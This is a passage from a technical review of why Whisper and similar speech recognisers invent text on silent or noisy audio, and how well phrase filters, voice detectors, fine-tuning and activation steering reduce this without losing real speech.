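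Suppose the list contains "thank you for watching" and "for more videos", and the transcript reads "thank you for more videos". The search matches the first phrase as far as "thank you for", then finds an "m" instead of a "w". Because "for" also begins the second phrase, the search jumps to the point after "for" in that phrase's branch of the tree and continues with "more videos", without going back over the text.

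In the optional step, the filter checks a match against the recording before deleting the matched text. Forced alignment takes the words as given and finds the best position for each of their phonemes in the recording. If somebody said "thanks for watching", the phonemes fit well and each lasts a fraction of a second. If the recording contains only fan noise, the phonemes fit badly, or one of them has to stretch over several seconds. The check takes extra computing and needs the original audio, which some services delete.

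### Why "thank you" cannot be on the list

Barański and colleagues put a text on their list only if Whisper had produced it more than four times for non-speech audio and a language model considered it sufficiently unusual in English. The cut-off was a log-probability of −10:

| Text | Log-probability | On the list |
|---|---|---|
| so | −7.76 | No |
| thank you | −9.22 | No |
| meow | −9.89 | No |
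| thank you for watching | −12.42 | Yes |
| thanks for watching | −13.32 | Yes |
| i'm not sure what i'm doing here | −28.97 | Yes |

"Thank you", the phrase Whisper most often invents, was left out because a filter that deletes it can remove more real speech than invented text. Suppose a call centre has 500 clips without speech and 9,500 with speech. If Whisper writes text for 40% of the clips without speech, and a quarter of those transcripts are "thank you", it invents the phrase 50 times. If callers say only "thank you" in 2% of the clips with speech, the phrase is real 190 times. The filter would delete almost four real remarks for every invented one.

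Because of this caution, the list loses most of its coverage. The eleven most frequent texts that it omits, from "thank you" to "meow", make up 39% of the invented transcripts in the researchers' large test. Another 33% are texts that Whisper wrote only once, so a list drawn from repeated outputs cannot contain them in full. The list can therefore completely match at most about 28% of the invented transcripts, although the filter can also delete a listed phrase from within a longer text.

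Which phrases a filter should delete depends on where it is used. Barański and colleagues suggest that software for doctors could delete anything that starts with "subtitles by", since no doctor is likely to dictate it. On a video platform, even deleting "thanks for watching" is risky, because presenters often say it.

### Decoding settings

The same researchers tested whether two of Whisper's settings could solve the problem without an extra program. They used their mixtures of short spoken clips and non-speech sound, and again counted transcripts with a loop or a listed phrase.

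One setting is the beam size, the number of partial transcripts that the decoder keeps while it writes. In the earlier toy example, beam search could have found the empty transcript that greedy decoding missed. In the experiment, larger beams made things worse. These are the results with noise only around the speech, with the last two columns calculated from the published shares:

| Beam size | Loop or listed phrase | Loop | Listed phrase |
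|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (greedy) | 19.5% | 15.2% | 4.9% |
| 3 | 28.0% | 17.1% | 13.1% |
| 5 | 28.2% | 15.2% | 14.8% |

The frequency of loops hardly changed, but listed phrases became three times as common. This may be because Whisper's software ranks finished candidates by average log-probability per token, which favours long, predictable phrases.

The other setting skips silent stretches longer than a chosen limit. It helped a little, lowering the rate from 19.5% to between 14.7% and 17.8%. A limit of 20 seconds gave the best result.

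### The comparison of remedies

For the main comparison, Barański and colleagues made new mixtures with sounds they had not used to build the phrase list. When they used a detector, they joined the segments it marked as speech into one file, which they gave to Whisper.

| Remedy | Loop or listed phrase | WER, noise around speech | WER, noise also under speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.3% | 104.8% | 112.0% |
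| Beam size of 1 | 21.3% | 107.2% | 112.3% |
| Skipping silence over 20 s | 14.6% | 39.8% | 53.7% |
| WebRTC detector | 12.5% | 68.3% | 75.4% |
| Silero detector | 0.2% | 8.0% | 10.8% |
| Loop removal and phrase list | 0.0% | 17.1% | 21.1% |
| Silero, loop removal and phrase list | 0.0% | 6.5% | 9.4% |

The two zeros for the phrase list are guaranteed because the researchers counted a transcript as hallucinated only if it contained a loop or a phrase from their list, and the filter had already deleted both. As in the earlier experiments, they did not count an invented "thank you" in any row, so the true rate for Silero is probably above 0.2%.

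The word error rates are more informative, because every invented word counts as an insertion whether or not it is on the list. By this measure, Silero alone works better than the text filter alone, and using both works better than using either one.

Long loops probably dominate these rates. Without a remedy, 21.3% of the files had a detected invention. If those files hold nearly all the errors, they contain about five errors for every word spoken. Long loops would explain why skipping silence left more files with inventions than WebRTC did (14.6% against 12.5%) but had a much lower WER. They also suggest that much of the text filter's effect came from removing loops, though the researchers did not test the filter's two parts separately.

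The best result still has a WER of 6.5%. If Whisper transcribed these spoken clips perfectly without added sound, as it did in the earlier experiments, all of that error comes from the added sound or the filters. The errors could include invented phrases not on the list, words the detector cut off, and real words the text filter deleted.

The researchers also tried removing background noise from the recording, but this did not reduce hallucinations. Cleaner sound may still help the detector. *The Voice on the Line* (2026), a study of telephone agents, counts how often a detector starts by mistake while the caller is silent. Retraining the noise filter reduced these false starts from 1.32 to 0.88 per minute, measured on the same calls used to choose the best version.

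### Why other studies disagree

Four published figures seem hard to reconcile:

| Study | Remedy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Silero, version 5 | Correct for only 61% of ESC-50 clips |
| Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala | WhisperX | Text for 5.24% of non-speech clips on average |
| Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala | Rebuilt phrase list | Text for 38.75% of ESC-50 test clips instead of 44.25% |
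| Zolkepli | List of 40,891 phrases | Exact match for 53.6% of large-v3's outputs on clips without speech |

The two detector figures measure different things. The 61% that Wang and colleagues report is the share of whole clips that the detector labelled correctly, before any recogniser ran. They don't say how they combined chunk decisions into a label for each clip, which can greatly affect the result. A five-second clip has about 156 chunks. If one chunk above the threshold were enough, and errors in different chunks were independent, a false alarm rate of 0.32% per chunk would mislabel 39% of the clips. A system that ignores very short segments would mislabel far fewer.

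The definition of speech also accounts for some of the 39 percentage points. Silero's developers counted laughter and screams as speech when they labelled their own test recordings, and ESC-50 includes laughter and crying babies. But only ten of ESC-50's fifty classes are human sounds, so they can account for at most 20 of those points.

The 5.24% that Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala report is the share of clips that still had text at the end, averaged over three collections. The detector let through about 5% of clips if Whisper wrote text for nearly every clip it received, or about 11% if Whisper wrote text for only 47% of them, its average without a detector. The detector may have been pyannote, the default in the WhisperX paper, rather than Silero. Pyannote's higher starting threshold blocks more noise.

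Two versions of the same detector can differ as much as two separate products. In the GitHub thread *VAD robustness to noise-only signals in ONNX v3 vs. v4 models*, a user reported that Silero's version 4 made two to three times as many errors as version 3 on ESC-50, UrbanSound8K and FSD50K, although it was better on noisy speech. A developer replied that the team "simply did not optimize for this metric" and later released version 5 with this problem in mind. The 61% figure is for version 5.

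A threshold that suits one version of a voice activity detector may not suit the next. *Foreground Voice Activity Detection* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.966 for both versions 5 and 6 on the researchers' own recordings, but at a threshold of 0.5 the F1 score is 0.728 for version 5 and 0.862 for version 6. The two versions separate speech from other sound equally well overall, but 0.5 is a better threshold for version 6.

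Barański and colleagues had such good results with Silero partly because their files contained speech. When Silero misclassifies a moment of noise as speech in such a file, Whisper receives that noise joined to a real sentence, whereas in a clip of pure noise it receives only noise.

The disagreement about phrase lists is easier to explain, because Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala tested their own list rather than Barański's published one. They built an eleven-entry list from part of ESC-50 and deleted only exact matches. It includes "thank you", "you" and "bf watch tv 2021", but not "so", Whisper's most common output for the UrbanSound8K clips. On those clips, the list lowered the hallucination rate only from 76.08% to 75.41%. This result shows that a small list works poorly on new sounds, but it is not a fair test of Barański's method.

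Zolkepli's list is at the other extreme, with 40,891 entries. About three quarters come from the full record of Whisper's output in Barański's large test, including many texts that Whisper produced only once. Both studies took most of their non-speech clips from AudioSet, so some entries may have come from the same clips that the list was later tested on. This overlap cannot fully explain the matches, because the match rate was even higher for turbo, whose outputs were not used to build that record.

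The long list would also be risky as a filter, because between 18% and 22% of the outputs for clips with speech also matched an entry exactly. Whisper may have invented some of these, since Zolkepli collected clips on which it had failed, but others are probably things people said. Zolkepli concludes that a phrase list works only "once the audio is already known to be blank", but at that point a developer can delete the whole transcript without a list. Such a list may be more useful as training material.

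### How much still gets through

Consider a day of calls with 450 pauses of four seconds each, half an hour in total. Wang and colleagues consider pauses of this length typical of call centres. Suppose Whisper writes text for 90% of the pauses it receives:

| Share of pauses that the detector lets through | Pauses reaching Whisper | Invented lines |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (no detector) | 450 | 405 |
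| 39% | about 176 | about 158 |
| 11% | about 50 | about 45 |
| 5% | about 23 | about 20 |

Even a detector that stops 95% of the pauses leaves about 20 invented lines a day. A phrase list that catches 28% of those lines would leave 14 or 15. The number left would probably be higher with clips this short, because Whisper often transcribes them as "so".

At the telephone study's rate of 0.88 false starts per minute, half an hour of silence would produce about 26, which suggests a similar scale.

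### Lost speech and missing filters

A detector can also remove real words, and the recogniser cannot restore them. In Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala's comparison, WhisperX rejected none of the LibriSpeech test clips and had a lower word error rate than plain Whisper. But the LibriSpeech clips are clear readings, and the false rejection rate does not count clips that lose only a few words.

Background voices are particularly difficult to handle. *Window Size Matters* found that TEN VAD did little better than chance when a babble of other voices was about three times as powerful as the speech. A stricter threshold would not help much, because the babble is also speech.

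Popular AI (2026), in *Why Whisper invents words during silence, and how to stop it*, recommends testing the settings on a short extract that has normal speech before and after the problematic silence. The detector should remove the invented text without losing quiet voices or short replies. *Removing Speech, Keeping Activities* (2026) tests detectors more systematically, running each one separately on a speech track and on the background sound. Detections in the background count as false alarms, and missed speech counts as a loss.

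Many installations of Whisper have no such protection. OpenAI's software does not put a separate detector in front of the model. Faster-whisper, a popular alternative, includes one, but users have to switch it on. Popular AI cites a user's report from September 2026 in which a microphone failed during a recording and Whisper turbo filled the gap with repeated Chinese phrases.

Companies that serve many users often run Whisper on general-purpose software for large models. Zolkepli points out that one such program, vLLM, lacks Whisper's thresholds for silence, confidence and repetition, and its control over the use of earlier text. Developers can still run a speech detector before sending audio to vLLM and filter the text that comes back, because both are separate programs, so Zolkepli's conclusion that detectors and phrase lists also disappear goes too far. Developers do have to add these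 filters themselves, and a model that produced no text for non-speech sound would need neither.

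## Can a model be retrained to stay silent without losing real speech?

Retraining can make a recogniser output far less text on non-speech audio, but the versions that output the least have so far also lost real speech. Wang and colleagues retrained a small part of Whisper large-v3 and cut its hallucination rate on city noise from 99.97% to 15.51%, while its word error rate (WER) on audiobooks rose by less than 0.1 percentage points. When they retrained the whole decoder in the same way, the hallucination rate fell to 0.01%, but the WER on audiobooks rose to 100%.

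### What an empty transcript teaches

Both experiments used fine-tuning, which continues the training of a finished model on a smaller set of new examples. To make a model quieter, developers use clips of noise, music or silence, each with an empty transcript. The only correct output for such a clip is the end token, so the loss, the number that training tries to reduce, is

loss = −ln P(end token | X)

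In the earlier fan example, the end token had a probability of 0.30 at the first step, which gives a loss of 1.20. Raising that probability to 0.81 lowers the loss to 0.21. Such examples probably fill a gap in Whisper's original training, where the end token rarely came first.

The loss is the same however the model arrives at the higher probability. It can learn to recognise a fan, or it can make the end token more likely for every sound. Suppose a caller quietly says "thank you", and training multiplies the weight of the end token by ten, either for all sounds or only for non-speech:

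| | Fan: "thank" | Fan: end token | Caller: "thank" | Caller: end token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 35% | 30% | 60% | 10% |
| More weight for every sound | 9% | 81% | 32% | 53% |
| More weight for non-speech only | 9% | 81% | 60% | 10% |

In the second row, the model no longer turns the fan noise into text, but it also drops the caller's thanks. Zolkepli calls this suppression, as opposed to discrimination, which means telling noise from speech. Like a stricter threshold, suppression reduces invented text but loses real speech. Better discrimination can reduce both errors.

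Testing on noise alone does not show whether a system can distinguish noise from speech or simply outputs text less often for both. Aparin and colleagues therefore measure the share of clips that the system treats as containing speech, separately for noise and speech. This share should be close to 0% for noise and 100% for speech, and both figures fall if the system is simply outputting text less often.

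### Calm-Whisper

Wang and colleagues suspected that only part of the decoder was responsible for the invented text. The decoder of large-v3 has 32 layers with 20 self-attention heads each. Each head collects information from the text so far, using its own weights. The researchers switched off the heads one number at a time, from 0 to 19, and tested the model on UrbanSound8K each time. Each number covers one head in every layer, so each test disabled 32 heads.

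Switching off head 1 reduced the hallucination rate by more than 30%, and switching off any of seven other heads also lowered it. The researchers describe the remaining twelve as robust against noise, because the rate rose without them. But the unmodified model had stayed silent on only three of the 8,732 clips, so the increase can have involved at most three clips.

They then switched off several numbers together:

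| Heads switched off | City noise clips with text | WER, easier LibriSpeech set | WER, harder set |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.97% | 2.12% | 4.07% |
| 1 and 6 | 50.16% | 5.70% | 5.48% |
| 1 and 11 | 70.03% | 3.80% | 6.07% |
| 6 and 11 | 57.08% | 2.37% | 4.66% |
| 1, 6 and 11 | 24.10% | 3.57% | 5.98% |
| 0, 1, 6 and 11 | 28.91% | 15.87% | 21.39% |

The paper concludes that three of the 20 heads account for over 75% of the hallucinations. Each head number refers to one head in every decoder layer, so the three cover 96 of the decoder's 640 heads. Their effects are not additive. Switching off heads 1 and 11 together helped less than switching off head 1 alone, and adding head 0 to the best combination made every result worse.

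Since switching off heads harms transcription, the researchers tried retraining heads 1, 6 and 11 in every layer instead. They froze all the other weights and trained on 105 hours of non-speech audio from AudioSet, MUSAN and DEMAND, a collection of background recordings from 18 environments. An epoch is one pass through this material:

| What they retrained | Epochs | City noise clips with text | WER, easier LibriSpeech set | WER, harder set |
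|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 99.97% | 2.12% | 4.07% |
| Whole decoder | 3 | 0.01% | 100% | 100% |
| Heads 1, 6 and 11 | 3 | 69.79% | 2.16% | 4.08% |
| Heads 1, 6 and 11 | 5 | 15.51% | 2.19% | 4.13% |

The last version, named Calm-Whisper, also produced fewer long hallucinations, with 91 outputs of more than five tokens compared with 742 before.

The retrained decoder in the second row presumably returned nothing for speech either, since its WER was exactly 100%, the same as that of a system that omits every word. The training data contained no speech, so the loss did not penalise this. In Calm-Whisper, the frozen weights and short training preserved the model's ability to transcribe. With more epochs, the WER rose faster while the hallucination rate levelled off.

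The 15.51% is probably somewhat optimistic, because Wang and colleagues used UrbanSound8K to choose the heads, decide when to stop training and measure the final result. A test on a second noise collection would show how much of the improvement holds for other noise. The researchers also did not retrain three other heads for comparison, so the benefit may come from changing only a few weights, whichever heads they belong to.

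LibriSpeech's read sentences are a weak test of whether retraining loses real speech, and the paper gives no false rejection rate for short replies. Whisper's most common output for these noise clips was "so", and Calm-Whisper could have become worse at transcribing a real "so" without much change in its WER on audiobooks.

Conformer-CTC, a recogniser with a different design, wrote text for 13.52% of the same clips without any special training. Even with its training, Calm-Whisper comes close to that rate but does not match it.

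### Quiet models that lose speech

Zolkepli examined two versions of Whisper that the developer Mesolitica had fine-tuned for Malay. Mesolitica's published training data includes hundreds of thousands of AudioSet recordings, among them a set of noise clips. The quieter version is based on turbo:

| Test | Turbo | Malay version of turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Room tone with words in the transcript | 59.5% | 16.7% |
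| Music with words | 96.7% | 31.0% |
| Other non-speech sounds with words | 80.7% | 9.3% |
| Spoken phrases recovered | 68.0% | 41.1% |
| The same phrases with room tone before and after | 67.0% | 35.4% |
| WER on LibriSpeech | 3.5% | 10.6% |
| Character error rate in a typical language | 0.078 | 1.259 |

The character error rate is the WER counted in characters instead of words, which suits languages written without spaces. The phrases, spoken by a computer voice, are ones Whisper is known to hallucinate.

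Zolkepli concludes that the Malay model learned to suppress text rather than to detect silence. The clearest evidence is a separate test with repeated words, in which the model returned no text for 58.0% of the clips.

The quiet model may also have recovered few phrases because it forgot most other languages while learning Malay. The phrases are in 83 languages, and about 92% of the clips are not in English, so a model that had forgotten most languages would miss many phrases even if it rarely stayed silent. Results from the other Malay model, based on large-v2, support this explanation. It wrote words for 76.0% of the non-speech sounds but recovered only 31.3% of the phrases, fewer than the quiet model. The claim in the paper's abstract that the quietest model recovers the fewest phrases is therefore wrong.

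Results on real Malaysian speech also suggest that the quiet model can still transcribe speech. Its WER was 60.7%, compared with 31.8% for turbo, but most of the difference came from the roughly 1% of clips that contained long loops. Without those clips, its WER was 33.9%.

Across the five versions of Whisper compared, those that produced more text from noise also tended to recover more phrases, with a correlation of 0.63. With only five models, a correlation of this size could easily be due to chance.

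### Teaching the invented phrases as real speech

Zolkepli's remedy is to train on both noise, such as music, with an empty transcript and recordings in which a voice really says "thank you for watching". The phrase is then correct only when somebody says it, so the model has to use the audio to tell the cases apart.

Since no collection of such recordings existed, Zolkepli made one:

1. From the list of 40,891 invented phrases, Zolkepli kept those seen at least twice, which left 3,882 entries with a median length of two words.
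2. Text-to-speech programs read the phrases aloud, in several voices for many of the languages.
3. Whisper large-v3 transcribed the clips, and Zolkepli discarded those whose phrase it could not recover well enough, or whose length did not fit the phrase.

This produced 29,112 clips, of which 22,845 went into training and 6,267 into testing. Zolkepli then put together two training sets that differ only in whether they include the synthesised phrases:

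| Material | Clips | Correct transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Non-speech sounds from FSD50K | 16,983 | Empty |
| Music | 7,170 | Empty |
| Room tone | 59 | Empty |
| Real recordings from the search for failures | 3,656 | Empty |
| Ordinary speech, much of it Malay | 5,801 | The words |
| Words repeated a known number of times | 2,514 | The same number of repeats |
| Synthesised phrases, in the larger set only | 22,845 | The phrase |

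Most of the runs used LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights W unchanged and trains a small correction:

W′ = W + 2BA

B and A are narrow matrices whose shared inner dimension is called the rank. A 1,280 by 1,280 matrix has about 1.6 million weights, but its correction at rank 64 has only about 164,000. Zolkepli tried 33 combinations of method, rank and learning rate (the size of each training step) on each of the two sets, for 66 runs.

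The following runs all used the highest of the three LoRA learning rates. "Real recordings" are the 4,421 clips without detected speech described earlier, and the last column is an average over 58 languages:

| Training of large-v3 | Real recordings with words | Phrases recovered | WER on LibriSpeech | Character error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 69.8% | 3.5% | 0.305 |
| Rank 16, without phrases | 97.9% | 58.5% | 3.6% | 0.537 |
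| Rank 16, with phrases | 61.1% | 81.0% | 3.5% | 0.385 |
| Rank 64, without phrases | 15.0% | 51.1% | 4.1% | 0.680 |
| Rank 64, with phrases | 47.8% | 82.7% | 4.1% | 0.398 |
| Rank 128, without phrases | 7.1% | 29.2% | 11.3% | 0.839 |
| Rank 128, with phrases | 24.1% | 81.6% | 4.7% | 0.464 |

In 31 of the 33 pairs, adding the phrases lowered the share of real recordings with words, by a median of 11.8 percentage points. It raised the recovery of spoken phrases in 32 pairs, by a median of 18.6 points.

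In nearly every pair, the model trained without the phrases produced more text on noise and recovered fewer phrases. Each run processed 16,000 clips, of which about 12,300 had an empty transcript when the phrases were left out and about 7,500 when they were included. Suppression alone cannot explain this result, because a model that had merely learned how often to write nothing should have produced less text on noise when trained without the phrases.

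Zolkepli's preferred model was trained at rank 64 with the phrases. Besides the results in the table, it reduced the share of room-tone clips with words from 61.9% to 2.4%. It is an odd example of the method's benefit, because adding the phrases at this rank made the model transcribe noise as words more often (47.8% instead of 15.0%), as it did in one other pair. Its advantage over the rank-64 model trained without the phrases was in recovering speech.

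Its WER of 4.1% is also just above the 4.0% that Zolkepli treats as the limit for a usable model. Of the models within that limit, the rank 16 version with the phrases stayed silent most often, but it still wrote words for 61.1% of the real recordings.

Training loss is a poor guide for choosing among such models. The LoRA runs with the phrases performed better than those without them, but their median final loss was higher, at 0.621 compared with 0.322. Empty transcripts are easy to predict, so a training set with more of them produces a lower loss.

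### The phrases, or just more speech?

The paired runs are good evidence that adding the synthesised clips helped, but not that the invented phrases were the reason. The clips also added speech in dozens of languages, while much of the other speech was Malay. Ordinary sentences in the same languages might have worked as well. Zolkepli did not test this, which would require a third training set with 22,845 clips of everyday speech in place of the phrases.

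The test with repeated words also suggests that the models were forgetting languages rather than learning to stay silent. According to Zolkepli, every run returned empty output for at most 0.6% of those clips, including the run that recovered only 29.2% of the phrases. The runs without the phrases may therefore have transcribed speech wrongly more often than they left it out. However, these runs had all trained on similar repeated words, so they could have done worse on other short utterances.

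Every retrained model did worse than the original across the 58 languages. The preferred model's character error rate rose 30%, from 0.305 to 0.398, while its accuracy on English hardly changed. A developer who tested only on LibriSpeech, which is in English, would have missed most of the damage. Each run covered less than half of its training set, so longer training might reduce or increase the damage.

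Phrase recovery, too, was measured on artificial speech. The test clips are separate from the training clips but come from the same text-to-speech programs, so the models may have learned something about the computer voices as well as the words. The improvement from 69.8% to 82.7% does not guarantee the same gain for people on a bad telephone line.

Zolkepli chose most of the non-speech clips because large-v3 had failed on them, so the starting point of 99.9% somewhat exaggerates the improvement. This selection probably does not explain most of the improvement, since large-v3 also wrote words for 89.9% of the FSD50K sounds, which were not chosen this way. The comparisons within pairs are more reliable because both models were tested on the same clips.

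The model produced words for 26 of the 42 room-tone clips before training and for one afterwards. With so few clips, the true rate after training could plausibly be as high as 13%.

Some training clips with empty transcripts may also have contained speech, judging by the published counts. Zolkepli's pool of 8,296 real recordings has 3,607 clips from annotated earnings calls, which contain speech, and 4,689 from the search for failures. If the 4,421 test clips came from that search, as their description suggests, at most 268 of its clips were left for training. Nearly all the 3,656 real recordings in the training set, which were given empty transcripts, would then come from the earnings calls.

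Unless Zolkepli trimmed these clips to passages without speech, a tenth of the smaller training set taught the model to ignore people talking, compared with a sixteenth of the larger one. That could explain some of the lost speech in the runs without the phrases.

### Which weights should change?

A layer in Whisper's network contains attention heads, which move information between positions in the sound or text, and feed-forward matrices, which then process each position separately. Zolkepli compared LoRA corrections to the attention weights alone with corrections to both the attention and feed-forward weights.

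When the training set included the synthesised phrases, correcting the feed-forward matrices as well as the attention matrices made the model output words less often at all 15 combinations of rank and learning rate, by a median of 13.3 percentage points. Without the phrases, it helped at only seven of the 15. The location of the trained weights mattered more than their number. With a 14.4-million-weight correction to both sets of matrices, the model still output words for 69.5% of the real recordings, compared with 89.6% for an attention-only correction with 62.9 million weights.

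Zolkepli concludes that learning to stop "lives in the feed-forward layers". Calm-Whisper contradicts this as a general rule, because Wang and colleagues retrained only attention heads and still removed most of the invented text from their test clips. However, their five passes through 105 hours of non-speech audio come to roughly 100,000 clips, compared with 7,500 to 12,300 in each of Zolkepli's runs, so the feed-forward layers may just learn faster than the attention heads.

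Zolkepli also concludes that the fault is in Whisper's weights, not in the decoding loop, the software that selects tokens and decides when to retry. The experiments show that new weights can reduce invented text without any change to decoding, but they don't rule out that decoding contributes too, because every test used greedy decoding without retries. Zolkepli planned to compare 34 decoding settings but did not run the comparison. Barański's team had already found that larger beams made listed phrases three times as common.

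### Non-speech audio in NVIDIA's Canary models

Developers can also include non-speech audio when they first train a recogniser. Puvvada, Żelasko and colleagues (2024, *Less is More*) did this with the first version of NVIDIA's Canary, an encoder-decoder recogniser for four languages. They added 300 hours of AudioSet recordings to about 81,000 hours of speech.

So small an addition would have had little influence if the training program had chosen clips in proportion to their total length. The researchers treated non-speech as a fifth language and gave each language a weight based on the square root of its share of the hours:

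weight = (hours in this language / total hours)^0.5

Non-speech makes up 0.37% of the hours in the transcription data, but this formula raises its share of the training examples to about 3.5%.

Puvvada and colleagues compared versions of the model trained with and without the extra non-speech audio on 48 hours of music and noise from MUSAN. Adding that audio to the training reduced the output by 26%, from 95.61 to 70.75 characters per minute. Some of the music has vocals, so some of the remaining text may not have been invented. In the test of fifteen recognisers described earlier, the finished Canary-1B still wrote text for 77.5% of the non-speech clips, including every silent one.

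Not all later Canary models improved on this figure:

| Model | Non-speech audio in training | Characters per minute on MUSAN |
|---|---|---|
| Canary-1B, test version | None | 95.61 |
| Canary-1B | 300 hours | 70.75 |
| Canary 180M Flash | Probably the same 300 hours | 91.52 |
| Canary-1B-v2 | 36,000 hours | 134.7 |

The entry for Canary 180M Flash is an inference. *Training and Inference Efficiency of Encoder-Decoder Speech Models* (Żelasko, Dhawan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the larger Flash model was trained on the first Canary's data, and NVIDIA lists almost the same speech collections for the small one.

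Żelasko and colleagues also removed training examples with more than 25 tokens of text per second of audio. Such examples can contain text that an older model invented, and they made training unstable after the researchers cut the decoder from 24 layers to four.

For Canary-1B-v2, Sekoyan and colleagues assigned each clip in the 36,000 hours of non-speech audio a random combination of input and output languages. This was meant to teach the model to return nothing whatever language the user selects. Their evaluation measures WER on speech with added noise but includes no test on non-speech audio alone.

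The missing measurement, 134.7 characters per minute, appears in NVIDIA's online model description, *Canary 1B v2*. That is about 22 words a minute, nearly twice the output of the first Canary, although the new model was trained on more than a hundred times as much non-speech audio.

The extra audio did not necessarily make the model worse. Canary-1B-v2 covers 25 languages instead of four, so it may transcribe more of the singing in MUSAN. A few long loops could also raise the average considerably, because the measure counts characters rather than clips.

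The order of training may matter as well. Sekoyan and colleagues finished with 10,000 steps in which they gradually evened out the mix of languages. They describe four groups of transcription and translation data for this stage and do not mention non-speech audio, so the model may have partly lost its ability to stay silent on such audio. They did not train a comparison model without the 36,000 hours of non-speech audio, so the effect of that audio on Canary-1B-v2 is unknown.

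## Can the behaviour be suppressed while the model runs?

A developer can also change the vectors inside a recogniser while it processes a recording, without changing its weights. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala did this in the decoder of Whisper large-v3. Their method cut the share of UrbanSound8K clips for which the model produced text from 76.08% to 2.74%, but it discarded 1% to 3% of spoken audiobook clips. Aparin and colleagues intervened in the encoder and lowered the hallucination rate on a large mix of noise from 86.88% to 27.33%. At that setting, the character error rate on a Chinese test set rose from 10.54% to 66.24%.

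### A direction that leads away from invented text

Both methods start with noise recordings, sorted into two groups: clips for which Whisper outputs made-up text and clips it handles correctly. For each clip, the model computes activations, which in large-v3 are vectors of 1,280 numbers. If the vectors differ consistently between the two groups, some direction in the vector space points from one group to the other.

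Suppose each vector had only two numbers. Two clips for which the model invented text have activations (3, 1) and (4, 2), and two clips it handled correctly have (1, 1) and (2, 2). The group averages are (3.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 1.5), so the direction from the first group to the second is (−2, 0). Adding it to a new clip at (3.8, 1.2) gives (1.8, 1.2), which lies among the correctly handled clips.

The groups in this example are linearly separable, meaning that a straight line (or a flat boundary, in more dimensions) separates them without error. To test how far this holds for Whisper's encoder, Aparin and colleagues averaged each clip's activations over time and trained a logistic regression for each layer. They trained on 61,896 clips and tested on 26,963 others.

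Averaged over all layers, the AUROC on the whole test set was 0.76 for Whisper small and 0.77 for large-v3, and it was higher in the last layers. The paper calls the groups linearly separable, but an AUROC of 0.77 means the classifier wrongly ranks nearly a quarter of the pairs with one recording from each group. The choice of training noise also mattered. For the small model, a classifier trained only on MUSAN's 930 noise recordings had an AUROC of 0.46 on WHAM!, a collection of background noise, which is slightly worse than guessing.

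As in the team's other tests, the labels come from Whisper's filter scores, not from the text, so strictly speaking the classifiers predict whether a clip will pass the filter.

Jasiński and colleagues instead used human labels on business calls that contain speech. Their linear classifiers reached an AUROC of 0.82 on the decoder's activations at layer 15. Classifiers on the other middle layers did almost as well, and those on the first and last few layers did clearly worse, so the information isn't confined to a single layer.

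### Adding the average difference

The simplest intervention, called activation steering, works as in the two-number example. Let v be the average activation of the correctly handled clips minus the average for the clips with invented text. While the encoder runs, the software replaces the activation h at every moment of the recording with

h′ = h + αv

where α sets the strength.

Steering did little to reduce hallucination in large-v3. With α = 2 at the last encoder layer, the hallucination rate fell only from 86.88% to 82.37%, while the word error rate (WER) on the easier LibriSpeech set nearly doubled, from 2.11% to 4.11%. Steering the small model at three layers together lowered its hallucination rate from 72.63% to 40.60%, but nearly tripled the character error rate on one of the two Chinese test sets.

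The results may be poor because v mixes many differences between the two groups. If the clips with invented text happen to include more engines, v partly points away from engine noise, and adding it changes properties of the sound that are unrelated to the problem.

### What a sparse autoencoder does

A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network trained on the activations of a finished model. It tries to split an activation into separate features that can be changed one at a time. It is based on the superposition hypothesis, that a network uses overlapping directions to represent more features than its vectors have numbers.

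Suppose a two-number activation represents speech as (1, 0), a hum as (0, 1) and a siren as (0.6, 0.8). The activation (0.6, 0.8) could then mean a siren at strength 1, or speech at 0.6 plus a hum at 0.8. A sparse autoencoder is trained to use few features, so it would represent this activation as a siren.

The network has two steps. The first turns the activation h into a much longer list of feature strengths z, and the second rebuilds the activation from them:

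z = σ(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂z + b₂

The function σ sets all but the strongest features to zero. Training adjusts the matrices W₁ and W₂ and the constants b₁ and b₂ to make the rebuilt activation ĥ as close as possible to h. After training, each column of W₂ is the direction of one feature. For large-v3, the list has 10,240 features, eight times the length of the activation, and about 50 are active at any moment.

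The autoencoder learns its features without labels for what they should mean. In *AudioSAE*, Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026) trained such networks on about 2,800 hours of speech, music and environmental sound, then looked for the recordings that activated each feature. They found individual features for laughter and sneezing, but none that reliably identified animal sounds. More than half of the features reappeared when they repeated the training from a different random start.

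Aparin and colleagues repeated their classification test with these features in place of the raw activations. For large-v3, the AUROC rose from 0.80 to 0.87 on UrbanSound8K and from 0.77 to 0.80 on the whole test set. It fell slightly for the small model. The strongest 50 to 100 features alone gave nearly the same score as all of them together.

### Steering with a few features

The classifier gives each feature a weight, which is positive if the feature makes invented text more likely. Aparin and colleagues kept only the features with the largest weights, 10 for large-v3 and 25 for the small model. They lowered those with positive weights, raised those with negative weights, and rebuilt the activation:

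z′ = z + α s z̄

Here s is −1 for a feature to be lowered, +1 for a feature to be raised and 0 for all others. z̄ is the feature's average strength over the training clips. The multiplication is done separately for each feature.

In the siren example, suppose the siren feature makes invented text more likely and has an average strength of 0.4. With α = 2, its strength drops from 1 to 1 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.2, and the rebuilt activation is (0.12, 0.16) instead of (0.6, 0.8).

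The researchers also tried multiplying or dividing the strengths by α. That cannot switch on a feature whose strength is zero, and it removed less invented text when they changed only a few features, so they chose addition. Its results depend on the encoder layer. The last column shows the character error rate on AISHELL-1, a collection of Mandarin recordings:

| Model | Layer changed | Hallucination rate | WER, easier LibriSpeech set | WER, harder set | Chinese character error rate |
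|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | None | 72.63% | 3.50% | 10.28% | 26.98% |
| Small | 12 (last) | 14.11% | 4.45% | 11.34% | 92.98% |
| Large-v3 | None | 86.88% | 2.11% | 4.02% | 10.54% |
| Large-v3 | 26 | 55.46% | 2.27% | 4.21% | 26.61% |
| Large-v3 | 32 (last) | 29.03% | 2.38% | 4.87% | 39.27% |
| Large-v3 | 26 and 32 | 27.33% | 3.70% | 7.58% | 66.24% |

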